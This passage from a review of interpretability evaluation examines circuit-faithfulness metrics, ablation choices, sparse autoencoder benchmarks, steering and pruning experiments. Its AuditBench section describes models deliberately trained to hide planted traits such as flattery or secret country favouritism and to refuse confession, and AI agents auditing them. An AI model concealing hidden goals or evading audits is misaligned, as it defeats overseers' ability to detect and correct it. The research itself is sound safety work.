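faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the margin is 4 for the full network, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed circuit. Faithfulness is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. An older formula divides the circuit's margin by the full network's without first subtracting the empty circuit's margin from each, which gives 0.50 for the same circuit.

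Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that lower the score of the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, which means it performs the task more strongly than the network it is meant to explain.

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. Both are based on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them. With k as the share of connections and f(k) as faithfulness at that size,

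performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher performance ratio is better, as is a lower model distance. A faithfulness of 3.48 raises the performance ratio, but it is 2.48 away from 1, further than the empty circuit's distance of 1. The performance ratio suits researchers looking for components that help with a task. Model distance is better for researchers who want to explain everything the network does, including its mistakes.

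### Known and unknown circuits in the same benchmark

For the planted circuit, Mueller and colleagues trained their own InterpBench-style network to identify indirect objects. They measured how often a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit got a higher importance score than one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing should average 0.5. These are some of their results for the same task on the planted network and on two ordinary ones:

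| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, model distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, model distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
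| Information flow routes, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Methods often rank differently on the planted circuit than on the ablation score. Exact patching did worse than random on the planted circuit and best on GPT-2. Information flow routes, which compares the outputs and inputs of components without changing anything, matched one of the integrated-gradients methods on the planted circuit but did far worse on both ordinary networks. Random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5 on the planted circuit, so gaps of a few hundredths there probably mean little.

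Integrated gradients over inputs did best when averaged over all tasks and both ablation scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Methods that used counterfactual activity to search for circuits beat those that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the final test also used counterfactual activity.

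They also tested methods for finding features that represent a particular step in a calculation. A researcher might propose that certain features represent carrying the one in 17 + 25. To test this, the researcher copies the activity of those features from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, into the network as it computes 17 + 25. If the proposal is right, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns features to fit the proposed step, did best overall, while SAE features were no better than the network's raw dimensions.

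In one model, the test seemed to locate the carry when each pair of sums differed only in whether a digit was carried, but it failed completely on randomly chosen sums. The features probably represented the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the first set of sums.

Later methods improved the ablation scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit-discovery methods from three teams. One team averaged the importance scores of four methods and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 for GPT-2 on indirect objects, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team filtered out connections that seemed helpful on some samples of the data and harmful on others. Its circuits had very low model distances on most tasks, but the distance was 0.45 on multiple-choice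 questions in Llama, where plain attribution patching had 0.09.

Arad and colleagues give no scores on the planted circuit for any of the new methods, so all the evidence of progress comes from ablation. A performance ratio of 2.43 is well above the 1 that the full network would get.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate a network:

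- how finely to divide the network into parts
- whether to replace the output of whole components, single connections or complete paths
- what activity to put in their place
- which positions in the text to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

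Replacing a component's activity with zeros removes everything it contributes. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences, or with its activity on another sentence, removes only what varies between sentences. If every test sentence follows the same template about two people in a shop, the replacement still carries information about the grammar, so the circuit has to supply only the names, whereas with zeros it may have to supply the grammar too. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

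The direction of the test matters for a similar reason. If researchers run the network on a corrupted sentence and restore the normal activity of the circuit's components, the restored information can spread through connections outside the circuit, and those connections may help produce the output. If they instead start with a normal run and corrupt everything outside the circuit, the information can flow only through the circuit.

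Miller and colleagues found that small, reasonable-looking changes of this kind often gave the same circuit a significantly different score. Their main example was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, which its discoverers had described as a set of connections but tested by replacing whole components.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

An ablation score that depends on these choices could still be useful if it put circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often it fails to do so. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, B (better) and W (worse). A score misranks the pair if

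Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Here Q is how often a circuit gives the same answer as the intact network, mistakes included, on 100 test prompts. To measure it, they replace everything outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, which they call resampling. On one task, which asks for a year later than a given year, they count correct answers instead. F is the faithfulness score on a separate set of 100 prompts. Their main version is

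F(S) = −average KL(p_network ‖ p_circuit)

KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the network's, so a higher F means a closer match. They also tried two measures based on the margin between right and wrong answers, one using probabilities and the other using logits, the raw values the network converts into probabilities.

They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in small pretrained language models, for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits largely by hand. In the first experiment, they edited the known circuits, replacing anywhere from one part to 75 per cent of the parts with others from outside the circuit. They used no discovery method here, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. In the second, they ran each of four discovery methods 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 circuits, and compared circuits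 from the same method and task.

These are the shares of pairs that the KL score misranked, with the edited circuits pooled from Geng and colleagues' counts:

| Circuits | Models | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | pretrained | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Edited | InterpBench | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Discovered | pretrained | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Discovered | InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

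Zeros were usually, but not always, the worst choice. For the edited circuits on the year task, the rate was 4.4 per cent with resampling and 53.4 per cent with zeros. On the indirect-object task, however, comparisons between the published circuit and edited ones went wrong 33.9 per cent of the time with averages and 3.9 per cent with zeros.

Changing the scoring formula made less difference. For discovered circuits in pretrained models, the two margin scores misranked 16.4 and 17.6 per cent of pairs under resampling, close to KL's 18.0 per cent. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations, or about 8 per cent, so researchers cannot rely on agreement between scores to show that a ranking is correct.

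Most of the resampling errors were small. Among the misranked pairs of edited circuits in pretrained models, the median loss was 1 percentage point of agreement with the network, and 12 per cent of the pairs lost at least 5 points. One point is about one prompt in a test set of 100, so some of the smallest reversals may be noise. With zeros, the median loss was 14 points, which is much too large to be noise.

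Q is also an ablation score, because it depends on resampling. The rates for ablation with averages and zeros therefore partly reflect disagreement between ablation methods, and the resampling rates are better evidence that the score itself goes wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can give the network's answers without using its mechanism. Their results show that the scores can be wrong about behaviour, but not how often circuits with the wrong mechanism score well.

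Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive unusual inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others. To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored normal activity on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one set corrected the ranking on both the validation and the test prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

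This is good evidence that context can determine which circuit scores higher. But with 50 attempts per pair, a similar search might also reverse some correct rankings, so the 96 per cent does not measure how often context is the main cause.

Testing only on InterpBench models would have made the scores look more reliable than they were on pretrained models. For discovered circuits, the misranking rate with resampling was about twice as high in pretrained models as in InterpBench models, and with averages it was more than twice as high. The gap was largest for circuits found with integrated gradients, where the misranking rate under resampling was 24.4 per cent in pretrained models and 2.5 per cent in InterpBench models.

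Part of that gap may reflect how easy the InterpBench models are. On each of the ten, circuits from integrated gradients agreed with the network at least 99.7 per cent of the time on average. Many pairs must therefore have tied, which lowers the misranking rate because Geng and colleagues count ties in the total but never as misrankings. They also caution that the two groups differ in their tasks, models and available circuits. For edited circuits tested with zeros, the misranking rate was about the same in both groups.

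### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a reliable score may not identify a single circuit, because several may explain the behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every possible explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the internal activity of the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

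Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and had to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, based on their frequency in the training text, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of words for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

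Judging by their circuits, the models seemed to process rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more connections, and in all five models, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. But the overlap was low even within a band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. The same-band overlap is equivalent to a Dice coefficient of about 0.56, far below the 0.82 that Melamed's annotators reached on Bible verses.

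Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections that appeared in every condition and added those found for only one band. The average accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain on that band, which suggests that the added connections did little that was specific to it. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy.

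The remaining advantage for a connection's own band was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points under resampling, but it was no longer significant with averages and almost vanished with zeros. The researchers also checked that their method could find a real difference. They trained small networks to copy a word or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. The method detected the difference in all six. Their evidence against specialisation in the language models does not cover individual features or positions in the text.

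The apparent quality of a circuit also depended on whether it was scored by individual connections or by whole components. In the stricter test, only the selected connections carry normal activity. In the looser and more common test, a component with at least one selected connection keeps all its outgoing connections. The looser test raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so it can make very different circuits look equally complete.

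Geng and colleagues found a related problem with InterpBench's answer key, which lists components. When they converted one model's key to connections by copying only the links drawn between the listed components, they got 30. To reproduce what the components did, they had to keep every outgoing connection, 587 in total. If the 30 are among the 587, a method that found exactly those 30 would have perfect precision and recall against the shorter key but only 5 per cent recall against the longer one.

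### An example with two redundant components

Suppose component R finds the right name in a sentence and passes it to components A and B. A and B can each write the name to the output without the other. A fourth component, X, does something unrelated. A circuit works if it contains R and at least one of A and B.

The table scores five possible answers. One column gives each answer's balanced F-measure against a single reference, R and A. The next gives its highest balanced F-measure against any of three acceptable circuits: R and A, R and B, or all three components. The last column treats R as required and A and B as permitted, as in an alignment reference, and gives one minus the alignment error rate.

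| Answer | Works? | Single reference | Acceptable set | Required and permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, A | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R, B | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R, A, B | yes | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R | no | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| R, X | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Scored against the single reference, the circuit containing R and B works but scores lower than R alone, which does not work. Marking A and B as permitted gives the working circuit a perfect score, but it also gives R alone a perfect score because the reference does not require at least one of A and B. Only a reference that lists every complete circuit gives all working circuits a perfect score and all broken ones a lower score.

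Discovery methods also have trouble with this network. Exact patching tests one change at a time. Removing either A or B makes no difference because the other still works, so both seem unimportant. ACDC would remove whichever it tested first and then have to keep the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences in the input can affect choices like this, which would explain why ACDC returned such different circuits for the same task. They also cite evidence of redundancy in real language models from earlier work, in which backup attention heads contributed more after researchers had disabled important ones.

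Which circuits are acceptable depends on the question. The behaviour doesn't need all three components, so a reference for the smallest sufficient circuit should exclude the circuit R, A, B. If A and B both contribute when the network runs normally, only R, A, B fully accounts for what it uses. If B becomes active only when A fails, the circuit R, A describes the normal run, and B belongs in an account of what happens after damage.

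InterpBench's training probably removes most redundancy of this kind. If A had a role in the program and B was an unmatched backup, B would still supply the old answer when A's activity was swapped, and training would penalise the model for not changing its output as the program requires. A model with a planted circuit is therefore more likely to have a single correct circuit than an ordinary network, where backups can survive.

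### Where the ambiguity comes from

In word alignment, much of the disagreement came from the annotators and their instructions. For example, the first guidelines did not cover dropped Czech pronouns. A planted circuit avoids this problem because researchers assign each component's role before training.

Repeated searches for circuits in an ordinary network can give different results, much as annotators can differ. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, only 1 to 2 per cent of the connections found for a single condition appeared in all three runs. Keeping only the connections found in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repetition helps to remove noise, as it does with annotators' slips, but it would not remove a bias that affects every run.

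Other differences come from the level of description. An annotator could equally record the eight links between *sont démunis* and *don't have any money* as one match between phrases. The 30 and 587 connections in the InterpBench example are likewise two descriptions of the same components. Neither count is wrong, but comparing an answer at one level with a reference at the other produces errors unrelated to the network.

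Redundancy is a property of the network, and researchers can test for it by disabling A alone, B alone, and then both, to see when the behaviour fails. Translation researchers had no such experiment to settle whether *démunis* corresponds to *money*.

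## Experiments on whether better interpretability scores give more useful results

A good ablation score does not show that a circuit will help someone change the network or find a fault in it. Translation researchers had tested alignment scores against translation quality, and several interpretability studies have since compared their own scores with success at another task, such as removing a bias from a model, making it write about a chosen subject, shrinking it, or finding a trait that someone has hidden in it.

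### Reconstruction, sparsity and practical tasks

Developers of SAEs have mostly relied on two scores. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once, and fewer is better. Reconstruction is how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces the original activity. If H is the model's average prediction error, then

loss recovered = (H with SAE − H with zeros) / (H normally − H with zeros)

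Suppose the error is 2 normally, 12 when zeros replace the activity, and 2.5 with the SAE. Loss recovered is then (2.5 − 12)/(2 − 12), or 0.95.

Both scores can reward the wrong thing. For example, an SAE with one feature for pigs and another for mammals needs both to be active on a text about pigs, because every pig is a mammal. An SAE with features for "pig" and "mammal except pig" needs only one. This improves sparsity, but the second feature arbitrarily excludes pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

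Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Besides reconstruction, absorption and a score for feature labels, they used five tests:

- Sparse probing checks whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text.
- RAVEL changes features so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks that it still gives the local language as French.
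- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier of professions that also relies on gender. Researchers delete the features most associated with gender and see whether the classifier improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- Unlearning suppresses features associated with biology and checks that the model keeps its other knowledge.

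With fewer than 100 features active at once, a design called BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, came fifth of the seven. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures (absorption and all the tests except unlearning). The oldest design, ReLU, had the worst reconstruction, yet its larger SAEs scored best on single-feature probing when more than 200 features were active.

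Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and label scores, but it worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also made most designs worse at removing spurious correlations. A developer who tracked only reconstruction would have missed both problems.

These results come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka autoencoders were no longer better at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

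The practical tests may also be at fault. Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited several of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One check tested 35 SAEs on artificial activity built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. Spurious correlation removal gave 11 of these SAEs higher scores than a perfect one. When it deleted 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with true quality when the test deleted 10 features. On a real model, they fell as training went on when the test deleted 50 or more. Chanin recommends against using either test.

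Matryoshka SAEs led on both of these tests, so the evidence for them now comes from the other three measures. Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well in the artificial setting. The broader finding that reconstruction does not predict usefulness is also less certain, because a noisy or invalid test can disagree with a good score. Chanin found that the benchmark's measures broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. The correlation was only 0.08 for similar SAEs, which are what developers usually need to compare.

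### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Researchers also use features for steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to change what it writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tests whether features with better label scores steer better. According to Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), it found some correlation, which was strongest for SAEs with few active features.

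The label score in that study comes from SAEBench and is a rater's accuracy on 14 passages, ten of them random. A rater that always answers "inactive" can therefore score 71 per cent.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering separately on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its response while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three gives a score of 0.

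| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activity. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns detection and steering together. LoRA retrains the model through a small set of added weights, and prompting asks the model to include the concept.

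The two SAE rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how the features were chosen. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Across the eight methods that work on internal activity and were tested on both tasks, the rank correlation between average detection and average steering scores is only 0.29. A feature can be active whenever a concept is present and still have little influence on what the model writes next.

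A high detection score here is weak evidence that a method has found how the network represents a concept. A method that only counted words, with no access to the network, scored almost as well as the best methods and far better than SAE features chosen by label. A language model had written the examples that contained the concepts, so their vocabulary was often enough to identify them. Similarly, GIZA++ could match human alignments without seeing a translation network.

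### What better labels changed

Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from automatic labels for SAE features. If a label was wrong, steering with the SAE used a feature for something else, while other methods could learn the labeled concept from 144 new examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak performance.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling features with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users mark their posts by subject. They compared each feature's activity with each tag using an adjusted F-measure:

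F = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. The weight w depends on how common the tag is and on a setting that Jørgensen and Hansen tuned. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, w was about 10, so wrongly matching a post counted about ten times as much as missing one. They then removed rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags.

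With these labels, SAE steering came close to the published LoRA score on several sites but stayed below prompting. It nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone. Removing the filter for effects on output made only a modest difference, so features chosen mainly for matching the tags also steered well.

The two studies selected features differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier one. Wu and colleagues needed a feature for each of 500 concepts, including concepts the SAE may have represented poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches. A detection score may be better at finding the concepts an SAE represents well than at finding the right feature for every concept.

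The comparison with LoRA is also less direct than it appears, because LoRA was scored on the old concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels too, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, so LoRA might have improved as well. The result shows that much of the SAEs' original deficit came from the labels or the choice of features, but not that SAEs and LoRA are equally good at the same task.

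Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the weight and other settings by checking how well the chosen features steered, much as Fraser and Marcu chose α by its correlation with BLEU. But they left one of their two layers and four of their eleven sites out of the tuning, so their results are better evidence that the method works on new material.

### Circuits used to shrink or retrain a model

CircuitKIT is a software library for finding circuits, scoring them and using them to modify a model. In July 2026 its developers, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, published comparisons of these steps in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first ran six discovery methods on GPT-2's indirect-object task.

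They scored each circuit's faithfulness in two ways, replacing everything outside the circuit with activity from a contrasting sentence (patching) or with zeros (ablation). They also counted how many of the 15 attention heads in the published circuit were among each method's top 15 components. The last column below comes from a separate experiment on a Llama model. It shows how much of its accuracy on yes/no questions the model kept when they removed the 30 per cent of components each method ranked lowest.

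| Method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads found | Accuracy kept after pruning (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 87% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients, adapted path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 93% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | not tested |
| IBCircuit, a learned mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 99% |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

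The first three methods have the same patching score, but their ablation scores range from 0.22 to 0.88. Contextual decomposition scored well on both but found none of the published heads, partly because 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs, which a list of heads cannot include. ACDC's scores may be low partly because Seth and colleagues forced its circuits, which vary in size, to a fixed size.

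The Llama experiment compared ten ways of ranking components, including some that use only the size of the weights or rank at random. Rankings with better patching scores on the same model and task tended to preserve less accuracy when used for pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

That rank correlation is uncertain, partly because pruning by four of the rankings left the model with only 50 to 52 per cent of its original accuracy, or about 38 or 39 per cent of questions right, which is worse than guessing. Differences among such badly damaged versions mean little, but they still affect the correlation. Seth and colleagues also caution that the correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and that its sign changes on other tasks. The result shows that a good patching score does not guarantee good pruning, but it does not show that a good score generally predicts bad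 pruning.

Other uses of the same rankings gave different results. Quantization stores most of a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and researchers can use a ranking to choose which components to keep at higher precision. The patching score did not correlate significantly with the accuracy kept (0.23), while the ablation score correlated fairly strongly (0.73), though across only nine rankings. Seth and colleagues suggest that replacing activity with zeros is closer to quantization errors.

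When only the 30 per cent of the model ranked most important was retrained, circuits did no better than random choices. The average difference across 16 comparisons was −0.001. Without the random baseline, the best circuit would have looked like a success, because it reached 69.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.7 for the whole model trained alongside it. The random selection reached 66.7.

A circuit ranking's value, like a word alignment's, seems to depend on what it is used for. A score that works for quantization needs new evidence before anyone relies on it for pruning.

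### Finding a trait that researchers planted

In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for unwanted behaviour that a model may be hiding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They planted each trait in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

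The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted trait. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 set-ups.

Chat alone succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised success to 58.0 per cent by using another language model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that looked inside the network did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model, and steering the model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 per cent.

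Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using quick tests of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the trait. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, which used them too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Lopez and Resnik's translation system had similarly failed to pick the best of its own candidate translations.

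A successful audit therefore shows that a particular agent, using a particular tool, named the planted trait, but not that the tool described the network correctly. With ten guesses, an agent that listed common faults such as flattery would also sometimes be right by luck.

There are good reasons to doubt that these success rates apply to traits nobody planned. The rates depended heavily on how the trait was planted. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits when the model had learned from documents, but its gains were much smaller on models trained with conversations, and largely vanished with the stronger training against confession. Earlier researchers had found that simple interpretability methods could expose the training data of some document-trained models. A planted trait may therefore leave traces that a trait acquired gradually throughout training does not.

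An unplanned trait may also have no short description to check a guess against. And since every model in the benchmark has a planted trait, the success rate doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a trait that isn't there, which could be as harmful in a real audit as missing one.

### How the studies were designed

| Study | What it compared | Simple baseline | Data shared by score and task | Tuning on the task |
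|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | over 200 SAEs | principal components, a standard way to compress data | same layer, mostly different text | same training settings for every SAE |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 methods | prompting, word counts | same concepts, different texts | steering strength chosen on half the instructions, tested on the rest |
| Seth and colleagues | 10 rankings for pruning | random choice, weight size | same task, different examples | no score fitted to the pruning results |
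| Sheshadri and colleagues | 13 tool set-ups | chat alone | some of the same models | tools developed on 12 of the 56 models |

All four experiments include a simple baseline, which changed the conclusion in three of them. Prompting beat every steering method, random selection worked as well as circuits for choosing what to retrain, and chat alone did about as well as several auditing tools. Karvonen and colleagues also note that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks.

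A test of whether an explanation of a network is useful has to use the same network for the score and the task. Reusing test cases is a bigger problem. Sheshadri and colleagues include all 64 audits for traits such as deference to users in their overall success rates, although they had also used models with those traits to develop their tools. This probably favours the tools over chat alone, so the failure of some tools is more convincing.

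None of the four repeats Fraser and Marcu's experimental design. Karvonen and colleagues have enough SAEs to do so, but they mainly compare rankings of designs. Seth and colleagues calculate correlations, but from only nine or ten rankings, whereas Davis and colleagues had 30 translation systems.

### Whether an explanation has to be useful

Some researchers would reject the premise of these experiments. Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which works towards practical safety tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. On the ambitious view, an accurate explanation is worth having even if it does not improve steering or pruning.

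One reason, according to Lee and colleagues, is that two models can behave identically on every test while one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. Knowing which is which matters even before the difference shows up in any task. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that their measures may miss insights researchers gain by examining features by hand.

Another reason is that a task tests more than the explanation. A useful tool can fail because an agent ignores it, just as Ayan and Dorr's best alignment did better or worse than others depending on how the system extracted phrases. Another method may also do the job more easily. Prompting, for example, works well partly because developers train models to follow instructions, and its success does not make any feature label false. A label's success on a task would not prove it true either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's misleading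 but helpful heat maps show.

These are good arguments against defining a correct explanation as a useful one, but explanations still need outside tests. Lee and colleagues themselves require claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified on chat text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. This feature would also have misled someone who only wanted to understand the model. Testing a prediction about new inputs would have exposed the problem, without comparing the feature with prompting.

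The steering experiments can help researchers choose a way to control a model and check a feature's label, if they keep the two results separate. Prompting works better for control, but checking a label only requires knowing whether changing the feature has the expected effect. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage that is less useful in a product, but they value it as a causal test. If increasing a feature labelled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, that supports the label, even though asking for baseball would have worked better.
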